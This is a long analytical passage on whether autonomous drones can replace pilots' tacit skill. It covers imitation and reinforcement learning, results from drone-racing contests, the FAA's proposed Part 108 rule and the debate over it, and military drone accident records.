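*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports work at Stanford University with a real radio-controlled helicopter, a harder test than a simulator. The helicopter completed four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had managed before, including a forward flip and a sideways roll. The researchers used a human pilot's flights to build a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, and to find a *reward function*, a formula that scores how well a flight is going. Software then searched for the controls that would earn the highest score, rather than copying the pilot's stick movements.

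A later version learned more from the pilot. No expert flies a difficult manoeuvre perfectly, or the same way twice, so Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) treated the pilot's attempts as distorted copies of a single flight he intended. Their algorithm lined the attempts up in time and estimated the intended path, which could be better than any one attempt. They report that the resulting controllers flew as well as their expert pilot, and often better. The helicopter performed whole airshows and made autorotation landings, which a pilot has to make when the engine fails.

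The helicopter learned to fly its hardest manoeuvre, which pilots call chaos, from an expert who demonstrated only flips on the spot. Rasmussen thought that skilled people are flexible because they can recombine routines they have practised. The software did the same on a small scale, though its engineers presumably had to specify the new manoeuvre.

The pilot, Garett Oku, still had one clear advantage over the software, which relied on a model of how one particular helicopter behaves. According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, he could pick up a helicopter he had never seen before and fly aerobatics with it.

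### How imitation learning works, and how its errors grow

Modern imitation learning mostly uses neural networks in place of decision trees, but the recipe has hardly changed. To train a controller for a delivery drone, engineers would do roughly this:

1. A skilled pilot flies many deliveries. Several times a second, a computer records the *state* (the camera picture, the drone's speed and tilt, and so on) and the pilot's action.
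2. The engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the controller's choice in a given state differs from the pilot's. The simplest loss is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they don't.
3. A training program adjusts the controller to make the average loss over the recorded states as small as possible. With the simplest loss, this average is the controller's error rate, *ε*.
4. The controller flies by itself.

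The error rate *ε* measures how often the controller would go wrong on the pilot's flights, so a rate of one in a thousand does not mean that it will fly almost as well as the pilot. Suppose the controller over-corrects for a gust and ends up two metres to the left of anywhere the pilot ever flew. The camera now shows a stretch of warehouse wall that appears in none of the recordings, and the pilot never demonstrated how to get back because he never needed to. The controller's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it may take the drone even further from where the pilot flew.

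*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a flight lasts *T* steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Over the whole flight, a controller that has only copied the pilot can receive a total penalty up to *T*²*ε* higher than the pilot's. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, that is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, equivalent to ten wholly bad steps out of a hundred. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra penalty would be *Tε*, or 0.1.

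The square appears because there are *T* chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can ruin up to *T* steps. The extra cost is 10 in the worst case, when every error falls on the first move. The controller then has a 10% chance of a wrong first move, which averages 0.1% over the flight, and a wrong first move leads to a hundred bad steps. If the errors fall evenly over the flight, the extra cost is at most about 5. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to this limit. By the formula they give, a 0.1% error rate leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

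Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner flies and the expert corrects it. The first controller learns from the expert's flights as before. It then flies, probably badly, and the expert gives the action he would have taken in each state it reached. The engineers add these corrections to the data, train a new controller on all the data so far, and repeat. The data gradually fills up with the awkward positions the software reaches and the expert's way out of them.

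Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost for a controller trained like this is at most roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the flight if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 1, the bound in the example is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for plain copying.

The 0.1 figure generously assumes that the controller achieves the same 0.1% error rate on the states it visits itself, which are messier than the expert's. The full guarantee for DAgger holds only after enough rounds of training. It also includes a constant that does not grow with the length of the flight but could easily be larger than 0.1.

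The assumption about *u* matters most for drones, because *u* depends on how easily mistakes can be undone. Over an open field, an expert who took over could correct the controller's mistake within a few steps, so *u* would be small. Next to a crane's cable, a single wrong action can end the flight, and then every remaining step is lost. In that case *u* is close to *T*, the bound goes back up to 10, and the expert's corrections provide no guarantee.

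DAgger is also difficult for a human expert, who has to say what he would have done at each moment of a failing flight he isn't controlling. If the skill is tacit, he may not know without his hands on the controls. For this reason, or for convenience, researchers often use a program as the expert. *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* (Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained with DAgger in a simulator. The corrections came from an algorithm that knew the drone's exact position and steered it along paths human pilots had flown. The controller learned to fly, but it learned its control movements from that algorithm rather than from the pilots.

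### Practice without a pilot

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. Engineers write a reward function and let a controller try actions in a simulator. The training program makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely and other actions less likely. At first the simulated drone crashes almost immediately, but after very many attempts it may fly in ways that nobody showed it.

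*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, learned from a reward with two main parts, one for progress towards the next gate and one for keeping that gate in the camera's view. Neither part specifies how to take a corner. Swift still learned to turn more tightly than the champions it raced, and it turned to face the next gate later than they did. The Zurich team suggest that human pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while the training encouraged Swift to optimise over a longer stretch.

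Swift therefore learned to do the same job as a pilot, though it does parts of it differently. This is good evidence that racing does not require the pilots' own knowledge, which may be all that matters to someone who wants aircraft without operators.

Engineers still contribute a good deal, especially in getting from the simulator to the real world. A simulation never matches the real drone exactly, and a controller can come to depend on the errors. The Zurich team recorded some real flights, measured how the drone's movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulation, built those differences into the simulator and continued the training. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, used by engineers at Delft University of Technology. They randomly changed most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or more in either direction,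 so that the controller could not rely on any exact value. On its fastest real lap, the drone stayed stable and finished even though the forces on it sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%.

That result should carry some weight in the argument about novel conditions. Nobody had to foresee the exact forces, because the training covered a broad range of variations on the real drone. This approach works for differences that engineers can express as a number and vary during training.

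### Racing against champions

Drone racing gives the clearest comparison between software and expert pilots. Human racers wear a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, and they fly through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. They practise for years and probably could not write the skill down.

For some time, autonomous drones performed poorly. Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed at the first academic contest, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, which is slower than walking. In 2019 a Delft drone won a million-dollar race between autonomous drones, but Fortune (2019) reported that it fell far short of beating one of the best human pilots. Kaufmann and colleagues put the gap between that year's two leading teams and human pilots at almost a factor of two. Three later contests show how quickly this changed.

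| | Swift (Zurich), 2022 | MonoRace (Delft), April 2025 | TII Racing (Abu Dhabi), January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Seven gates, three laps of 75 m | Eleven gates, two laps | Indoor course of gates |
| Sensors on the drone | Stereo camera, forward camera and motion sensors | One forward camera and motion sensors | One forward camera and motion sensors |
| Human opponents | Three champions, after a week's practice on the track | Three world champions, in a knockout tournament | One world champion, over nine heats |
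| Result | Software won 15 races of 25 | Software won all three rounds | Human won 5–4 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Some of its advantages had little to do with expertise. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensors measured accelerations that a person on the ground cannot feel. But its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as the pilots' cameras. Swift lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent's drone, four because it hit a gate and only two because it was slower.

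The Zurich team had used a motion-capture system around the track to collect training data. The Abu Dhabi organisers did not allow this in 2025. They supplied identical drones, chose the hall and forbade precise measurement of the course. UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* describes the course as visually sparse. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where some of the Delft work began, says that no autonomous drone had previously beaten human champions in an international competition.

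Delft's fastest run took 16.56 seconds, while human pilots who finished their heats mostly took between 19 and 24. The drone reached about 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), from another team at the championship, reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the time trial, so Delft was well ahead of what most software could do. The knockout results are less impressive than they first appear, because they show no finishing time for any of Delft's three human opponents, or for the Delft drone in the final.

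Its record outside the tournament gives a better idea of how often it crashed. The team trained six networks, some to fly cautiously and some to fly fast. The most reliable one completed 88.4% of 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or to development work. The network that won the time trial completed five flights out of seven, a rate that is acceptable in racing but would not be for parcel delivery.

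Both crashes of the network that won the time trial had the same cause. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which made its readings badly wrong, and the software could no longer track the drone's position. The engineers found the cause in the flight data and added a check that replaces the measured acceleration with the one predicted by a model of the drone when the two differ too much. The network finished two of four flights before the change and three of three after it. These numbers are tiny, but the episode shows how the machine gets the expertise. People who were not flying the drone diagnosed the fault after the crashes and built the fix into the software before the next flight.

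The drone coped better with a faulty camera cable, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten recorded flights. It could complete the course with half the pictures corrupted, because the software ignored implausible gate positions and relied on its model of the drone between usable pictures. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, passed through one gate and hit the next.

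By January 2026 human pilots seem to have learned something about how to race against software. Dajani (2026) writes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that Minchan Kim, a South Korean champion, often let TII Racing's drone take an early lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. Kaufmann and colleagues had pointed out the weakness in 2023. Human pilots slow down for safety when they have a comfortable lead, but Swift flew flat out regardless because it had no information about its opponent. In Abu Dhabi, with the score at 4–4, TII's drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. It was the fastest autonomous drone at the event, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight*.

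Recovery and lighting are old problems for these systems. The Zurich team had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, whereas human racers can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. Swift also needed the track to look as it had in training, so a change of light could make it fail. The team thought training in more varied conditions would help. More than two years later, TII's Aaesha Al Shehhi explained her team's difficulties to Dajani in much the same way. Lighting the drone had not trained for could affect its camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors until it lost control.

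### Flying in unseen places

Each team in the race also knew roughly where the gates were, which helped its controller. The Delft drone compared its camera view with a stored map, and its vision software relied on the gates being rectangular. Bahnam and colleagues concede that people adapt to gates of another shape without training.

The AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest run by the American defence company Anduril, held its semifinal in California without a map of the course. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next, which one of its makers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving round a flat. The team broke some drones but came ninth out of fifteen and qualified for the final. A Kazakh team's drone took off at full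 speed and hit the frame of the first gate. The Czech team's software could fly an unfamiliar layout, but the team gave up most of the speed to do it. The final in Ohio is easier in one respect, because AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* let the finalists refine their code on the course itself before race day.

Delivery and rescue drones need to understand more than gates. Many engineers hope to get this understanding from *pretrained models*, which learn from large general collections of pictures and text before anyone adapts them to flying. Such a model could recognise a red bicycle even if the drone's makers had never photographed one. Some researchers also want language models to help with in-flight emergencies.

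In August 2026 the German innovation agency SPRIND held a contest that called for this sort of recognition from drones with no pilot or satellite navigation. SPRIND's *Decisions from the Air* (2026) gives two example tasks, delivering a parcel to house number 14, in front of the red bicycle, and finding an injured person in a blue shirt in a wood. The weather that week ranged from rain at 17°C to strong sun at 29°C. In one version of the search the person tried to get away, and the winning drone, from the University of Klagenfurt, kept following him while he hid, let off smoke flares and opened an umbrella.

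This is a considerable advance over Swift, which could fail if the lighting changed. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because the teams had 14 months to prepare, test and revise their systems. SPRIND does not report the share of missions that failed or how much any team's results depended on a pretrained model. It does stress how hard it was to get everything working on the day.

Software has also made some progress towards Oku's ability to fly an unfamiliar machine. *SkyDreamer* (2025), another Delft project, uses one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, at up to 21 metres per second in real flight. During flight, the network estimates properties of the drone, such as the camera angle, and adjusts to them without an engineer, so engineers can move it quickly to another drone. It is still some way from being able to fly any aircraft.

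### What recordings of flights leave out

All of this makes it hard to argue that machines cannot, in principle, acquire tacit skills. A more careful defender of human operators would ask what the data lacks. The data used for imitation learning, at least, has some definite gaps.

A log of control movements does not include the cues that prompted them. Pfeiffer and colleagues tried to recover some of these cues from recordings of where 18 experienced pilots looked while flying a simulator. They trained a network to predict the pilots' gaze from the camera images. A controller given the network's output completed the race course in 88% of attempts, compared with 61% for one given the raw images and 55% for one given a set of tracked points. The comparison took place entirely in simulation, and all three controllers had exact data on the drone's motion, which a real drone lacks.

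Even so, 27 percentage points is a large gain from information that operators rarely think to mention and ordinary flight logs do not contain. The result supports both sides. The pilots' attention contained useful information that the controller had not worked out from the pictures alone, and engineers captured part of it with an eye tracker. But they could not capture how the pilots interpreted what they saw. An eye tracker would record that an operator glanced at the crane over the yard, but not that he was checking whether its arm was turning against the wind.

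Flight logs also omit the options a pilot rejected. Suppose an operator flies past an open field and lands the parcel in a car park. The log is the same whether he ruled out the field because of horses or never noticed it. A controller trained on the log could learn to prefer car parks. The loss may be small for routine decisions, since the fire commanders Klein studied seldom compared options. Reinforcement learning also avoids much of the problem, because the software tries bad options itself in simulation and is penalised for them, but someone has to include hazards such as horses in the simulation.

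The most serious gap in the training data is emergencies. Pilots have few of them, and researchers often remove the ones they find. Pfeiffer and colleagues discarded laps with crashes, which was sensible for teaching a drone to race but doesn't help teach it what to do when a flight goes wrong. Larger collections, such as the combat footage from Ukraine that developers use as training data, probably contain many more emergencies.

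An average error rate can also hide the problem. Suppose that one delivery in 10,000 meets a swinging crane load. A controller that does the wrong thing at every step of that flight adds only 0.0001 to its error rate, a tenth of the 0.001 in the earlier example. Its makers could easily miss the failure, or decide that their effort is better spent on gusts.

Simulation can supply any number of emergencies, provided that somebody has thought of them or can produce them by varying something already in the simulator. Random variation had prepared the Delft drone for forces well away from those in its nominal model. But in a separate race at the same championship, with four autonomous drones flying together, it caught up with the slower ones and hit one, because its engineers had given it no way to detect other drones.

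## The view that aircraft can be made safe without pilots' expertise

Supporters of a third view want to deal with most of a pilot's hard cases by arranging flights so that the pilot's tacit knowledge is seldom necessary and its absence does little harm. They therefore do not need to show that software has this knowledge or could acquire it. For example, the Delft drone could not have hit a rival if the organisers had sent the drones round the course one at a time. The race would have been less exciting, but nobody would have had to teach the software to see other drones.

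Part 108, a rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025, would put much of this view into American law. It covers flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground can see the drone directly. Companies now usually need an individual waiver from the existing rules, Part 107, to fly this way. AUVSI, which represents drone companies, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" holds them back. Part 108 would make such flights routine for purposes including package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying (FAA, 2025). A contributor to Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, thinks the FAA may be right to expect a smaller role for pilots, because nobody could add thousands of small drones to crowded airspace without software that makes decisions on the spot.

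### Operating limits as a substitute for judgement

A pilot who reaches the warehouse yard and turns back because the gusts feel wrong is using judgement. An operating limit replaces that judgement with a comparison between the measured gust and the strongest gust the designers have allowed for. Somebody had to use judgement to choose the limit, but they did it at a desk, with test results and time to debate it.

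Under the proposed Part 108, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres), take off from designated sites with controlled access, and keep away from large open-air gatherings such as concerts. The FAA would have to approve every area of operation. To get approval, a company would mark the boundaries, estimate the number of daily flights, and show that it had radio coverage and a procedure for losing the link to a drone. The proposal also sorts places into five categories by population density, with tighter restrictions where more people live.

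For lower-risk work, a company could get a permit with fixed limits. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) describes eight types of permit.

| Permit | Size of fleet | Heaviest drone | Most densely populated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | Up to 100 | 55 lb (25 kg) | Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | Fewer than 25 | 110 lb (50 kg) | Category 3 |
| Agriculture | Up to 10 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | Category 1 |
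| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb (25 kg) | Category 3 |

A farm drone would be allowed to weigh 24 times as much as a delivery drone, but only over the least populated land. Companies that wanted larger fleets or heavier aircraft would need a certificate, and the FAA would examine their plans more closely before issuing one.

A numerical limit can replace a pilot's judgement only as far as the number reflects the danger, and population density reflects it imperfectly. *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, by the University of Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab, pointed out that a place may be crowded at noon on a weekday and almost empty at three on a Sunday morning. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), companies that fly over mines and building sites similarly objected that fences and gates keep people out from under their drones, however many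 live nearby. A pilot could see on camera whether anyone was below, but the Notre Dame lab proposed combining maps with live data, which would give the job to better software.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that population density is an even worse guide to the risk of a midair collision, because low-flying aircraft can be common where few people live. Yet Part 108 would not require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. In most other places, the pilot of such an aircraft would have to give way to the drone.

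DLA Piper reports that balloonists and crop-spraying firms were among those who objected. The proposal would also forbid drones from sending the position signals that crewed aircraft use, so even a pilot equipped to receive those signals would not see the drone on a display. The person directing the drone would no longer need a pilot's expertise, but this part of Part 108 would still rely on the expertise of pilots in other aircraft, who would have to spot a small drone by eye.

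Conditions can also change after take-off. If gusts exceed the limit while the parcel is hanging over the yard, the drone has to detect this and needs a safe way to stop.

### Harmless failures and acceptable losses

One way to stop safely is to make the crash harmless. The damage a falling drone can do depends largely on its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. DroneXL gives the top speed under Part 108 as 87 knots, or about 45 metres per second. At that speed a 25 kg delivery drone carries about 25,000 joules. If a parachute slows it to 5 metres per second, about 310 joules remain. A 600 kg farm drone descending at the same speed would hit the ground with 7,500 joules, so low weight matters too.

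A parachute is especially attractive in novel conditions because it slows the fall, whatever the cause. A bird strike and an unforeseen software fault would both end in a slow descent if something triggered the parachute in time. An automatic landing or return to base has some of the same advantage, but needs an aircraft that can still fly. Even people who want to keep pilots rely on such fallbacks. In DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025), a coalition of drone groups argues that ordinary radio frequencies are good enough for thinly populated areas, because a drone that suffers interference flies itself home.

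But a fallback that is harmless over a field may do harm elsewhere. A parachute needs height to open, and gusts in the yard could blow the descending drone into the crane or the people in helmets. A slow descent onto a motorway could cause a pile-up. DroneXL found almost nothing in the proposal about flying over moving vehicles, apart from a risk analysis for the more complex operations.

With a certificate, a surveying drone weighing up to 1,320 lb could fly over all but the most densely populated category of area. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 39 American unions, opposed letting drones that heavy fly over people. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025), it asked for a limit of 55 lb over people while the FAA gathers evidence. The heavier drones can be safe over a town only if they very rarely fail.

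When nobody is aboard, a company can also choose to accept the loss of some aircraft, which an airline carrying passengers could not do. Suppose that a remote operator costs $10 per flight and a drone costs $10,000. The operator pays for himself in saved drones only if he prevents at least one more loss than he causes in every 1,000 flights. The company can reason this way only about its own property, because the people underneath have not agreed to the risk and a customer waiting for insulin may be harmed if it doesn't arrive.

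Operating limits are a much better substitute for a pilot when it is acceptable not to fly. A delivery drone that turns back whenever its software is unsure will disappoint some customers, but a search drone that does so may leave someone stranded. Jason Day, who writes about public safety for the trade site Autonomy Global, thinks Part 108 suits preplanned, automated missions much better than emergency work, which people direct as events unfold. The Notre Dame lab likewise told the FAA that many emergency flights depend on a pilot who works with the software and makes "critical real-time adjustments". The rule might not affect all of these flights, since DroneXL understands that public agencies could keep using their present authorisations.

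### Expertise in design, testing and fleet procedures

Supporters of this view would add that engineers and planners put the expertise into the aircraft and the way a company uses it. Under Part 108, a manufacturer would have to build in backup power and propulsion, write operating instructions and test-fly the design for 150 hours without a failure that made it unsafe. Data services, run by the drone company or a contractor, would plan routes that keep drones apart and check that each drone stays on its route. An article in Commercial UAV News argues that the FAA would in effect be certifying "the logic that governs" the aircraft, including how it responds when something goes wrong.

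Experience can also spread more easily through a fleet than among pilots. If one drone hits a crane's cable, engineers can change the software on all of them, as the Delft team did on a small scale with its accelerometer fault. Holbrook and colleagues found that airline pilots rarely report the adjustments they make.

However, the 150 hours of testing would reveal little about rare events. Suppose that unsafe failures occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of flying 150 hours without one is *e*^(−150*λ*). If *λ* is 0.02, or one failure every 50 hours, that chance is still about 5%. Flying 150 hours without an unsafe failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only designs that fail more often than once in 50 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would average ten unsafe failures a day.

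No company would tolerate that, and manufacturers would have other evidence, such as tests of components. But much of what they learn about rare events would have to come from flights over real streets, so the reports that companies send in would matter a great deal. The FAA wants reports of unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any damage above $500, as well as routine data such as each drone's flight hours. The coalition of drone groups thinks this would create far too much paperwork for everyone. It wants companies to report incidents and anomalies to the manufacturer instead, which would send the FAA one safety report a year.

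That might be enough for crashes, but it would probably miss many of the flights that almost went wrong, and it would slow the spread of lessons between manufacturers. When there is no pilot to notice an odd approach to the yard, somebody has to find it in the data afterwards.

### What people would do under Part 108

The proposed rule has no role for a pilot. The company would hold the responsibility that a pilot holds now, and it would appoint people to two other roles.

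The *operations supervisor* would have final authority over the safety and security of all the company's flights, but would not direct them individually. The FAA would not issue a licence for the job. The company itself would have to make sure that the supervisor was qualified by training, experience or expertise.

The *flight coordinator* would oversee the flights and, as the FAA puts it, "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Coordinators would need no pilot certificate either, only five hours' experience with that model of drone in the past year. One coordinator could oversee several drones if the manufacturer's instructions allowed it. According to DroneXL, those instructions would also determine whether a flight needed a coordinator. If a manufacturer designed a drone to fly without one and the FAA accepted the design, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

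Coordinators could not fly by hand, because the FAA would require a *simplified user interaction*, which rules out joysticks, throttles and pedals. They could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens to send only simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading. These commands could influence navigation but not motion control. A drone that needed no coordinator would have nobody in or on the loop during the flight.

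In the parts of its proposal quoted by DroneXL, the FAA explains this smaller role for pilots. It says that pilots have less to do as drones become more autonomous, that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, and that nobody is on board to take control. It also contrasts these drones with those flown under Part 107, which depend heavily on hand flying by individuals who may not know the rules. The FAA would therefore "reassign most functions performed by a pilot" to technology and hold companies responsible for the result.

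Much of this describes where the industry is heading, not whether flights are as safe without a trained pilot. That no one is on board is also a weak reason to drop certification because, as the Transportation Trades Department replied, the person on the ground still has many of a pilot's duties, at least in part.

The comparison with Part 107 is more persuasive. A Part 107 certificate requires a written test of regulations and basic aviation knowledge, but no test of flying skill. If software does the flying and a company answers for it, there is less reason to test each employee on the regulations. But this argument concerns codified knowledge. It does not settle whether someone who has flown hundreds of deliveries would notice trouble sooner than a coordinator with five hours' experience.

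### People moved to other tasks

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, rejected the idea that autonomy removes people. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it argued that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that the software sets limits on the decisions they delegate to it. It valued unmanned systems for extending what people can do. It also advised the Pentagon to stop grading machines by their level of autonomy and to ask which decisions machines should make and which people should make, at each level of command and each stage of a mission.

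Part 108 fits this description fairly well. A company could employ a person to plan routes and write emergency procedures, a job that DroneXL compares to a dispatcher's. CSIS says safety under the proposed rules would come from a "distributed system" of people, software, networks and automated services.

However, moving people's role to new jobs does not necessarily preserve the pilots' knowledge, because those jobs may go to others. If a company replaces ten experienced pilots with a route planner and two new coordinators, people remain in the system, but the company loses most of what the pilots knew. On a flight with no coordinator, human supervision means only that somebody in an office is answerable for the drone.

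The board's claim usefully corrects talk of "unmanned" aircraft, but it cannot show that a particular change is safe. Safety depends on who takes the new jobs, what they know and whether they can act in time.

### The objection that Part 108 removes a safety backstop

By January 2026 the proposal had drawn 1,025,014 comments. FLYING, an aviation magazine, describes a wide divide between pilots and the drone industry, but the industry was also divided over the flight coordinator. DLA Piper reports that industry groups and many drone companies opposed the ban on manual control. They argued that it "eliminates the safety backstop of human intervention" and would stop existing work that relies on skilled pilots.

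Training organisations objected that flight coordinators would not need a certificate. Pilot Institute, which runs courses for drone pilots, told the FAA that airline dispatchers need 200 hours of approved training and a certificate, whereas flight coordinators would face no standard test. In a comment quoted by DroneXL (2025), it warned that companies could therefore devise minimal courses and put the public at risk. It wanted coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights.

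The Transportation Trades Department asked for training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. It called five hours too low and noted that pilots in other commercial operations need at least 25 hours of paid flying with a check pilot. It also objected to counting training flights towards the five hours, because training "never fully replicates" the real work. Of these comments, this one comes closest to an argument from tacit knowledge, but the unions did not say what training leaves out or offer evidence that the omission causes accidents.

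Pilot Institute and five other groups also proposed an alternative for low-risk flights beyond visual line of sight. A certificated remote pilot would be responsible for each flight, either flying by hand or following a simple preprogrammed route. The pilot would pass a further test of 40 to 60 questions and have ten hours' experience with the model of drone. Most could use the drones they already own, without the new approval that Part 108 would require for aircraft. The scheme would cover three kinds of flight:

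- flights up to half a mile from the pilot, or two miles with an observer or a ground-based system for detecting other aircraft
- farm work, normally no higher than 50 feet
- flights within 200 feet of a structure, trees or terrain, where crewed aircraft seldom go

The coalition argues that pilots have flown safely beyond visual line of sight for years under waivers. This experience is relevant, but the coalition gives no accident rate, and the FAA had approved those flights case by case. Its scheme also depends heavily on operating limits, and a pilot flying at 50 feet over an empty field has few serious accidents to prevent. The coalition would leave the FAA's plan largely in place for autonomous flights, including deliveries over houses.

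Ten hours and a written test would not produce an expert in Cummings's sense either, since she reserves the word for people who have handled very different conditions. The alternative would mainly preserve what experienced pilots already know by letting them keep flying, and it would also protect their businesses. The other side has commercial interests too. CSIS notes that Amazon Prime Air and Wing, two drone delivery companies, sat on the committee whose recommendations formed the basis of Part 108.

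The ban on joysticks probably does not cause the most serious loss, because a coordinator who notices the crane's arm turning can press a button to make the drone climb. The interface would matter if the menu lacked the right response, such as moving two metres sideways to clear a cable.

More worryingly, the rule does not guarantee that anyone will be watching, or that whoever is watching has seen enough flights to recognise an unusual one. Five hours could consist of sixty five-minute deliveries, all of them uneventful. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts also found the proposal's distinctions about oversight inconsistent.

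### The state of the rule in December 2026

Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. The FAA missed the deadline, and the review was continuing on the morning of 8 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). AUVSI pressed the government to publish, while the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, had asked for another proposal before the final rule. The association wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position.

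The FAA may have changed the flight coordinator's role in the final text, but it has given no public sign of doing so. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another electronically.

### Where the three views part

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes all automation or all operating limits. People who want operators in the loop expect them to rescue aircraft that software would lose, while supporters of limits and parachutes doubt that such rescues are common enough to matter. Supporters of machine learning expect trained software to cope with novel conditions, while others expect it to fail in those conditions or would rather keep aircraft out of them. People also disagree about whether operators who only supervise stay expert enough to help when the software cannot cope.

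## Do remote operators save aircraft more often than they lose them?

Nobody knows how many military drones operators have saved, because somebody usually writes a report when a drone crashes, but there is seldom anything to report when an operator prevents a crash. The figures on losses are much better, though most describe aircraft that flew more than ten years ago. The best evidence on rescues comes from airliners.

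### What military accident records show

Williams (2004), an FAA researcher, sorted accidents involving five types of American military drone by cause in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. One accident could have several causes. The "human factors" category included operators' mistakes as well as displays that left out something the crew needed and alarms that did not get their attention.

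| Aircraft | How it landed | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | By hand, from beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing errors (7) |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | By hand, from beside the runway | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing errors (46) |
| Predator (Air Force) | By hand, from a ground station with a camera view | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural errors (6) |
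| Shadow (Army) | Automatically | 24 | 5 (21%) | No single one |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | Automatically | 3 | 1 | Mission planning |

The landing errors on the Hunter and Pioneer probably happened because the steering reverses, from the pilot's point of view, when the aircraft flies towards him. The pilot stood by the runway and used a control box like a model-aircraft hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew away from him, moving the stick left sent it to his left, but when it came back to land, the same movement sent it to his right. Pilots had to reverse their movements without stopping to think, which is clearly a bodily skill, and they often got it wrong.

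Predator crews mostly made mistakes with procedures. One crew, handing the aircraft over to another ground station, did the checklist in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. Another pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight. The key sequence for the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. Investigators can fairly call these human errors, but a better interface would have prevented some of them without removing the operator.

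Williams found in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006) that handovers cause trouble on almost every type of drone. In one case, the automatic landing system damaged a Shadow, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna never received it. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, their ground station was still waiting for an acknowledgement and sent the command to that aircraft, which also crashed.

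Later figures vary widely. Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist assisting the Air Force's research laboratory, said in a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that equipment was the main cause of Predator mishaps between 1997 and 2006, but that human error had caused 83% of recent ones. The Army's share was much lower. *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) examined 288 accidents from the financial years 2011 to 2015, and the reports attributed 69 (24%) to human error. A human factor, often a bad decision, contributed to 42 of 77 accidents and mishaps involving medium and large drones in the 12 years to 2024.

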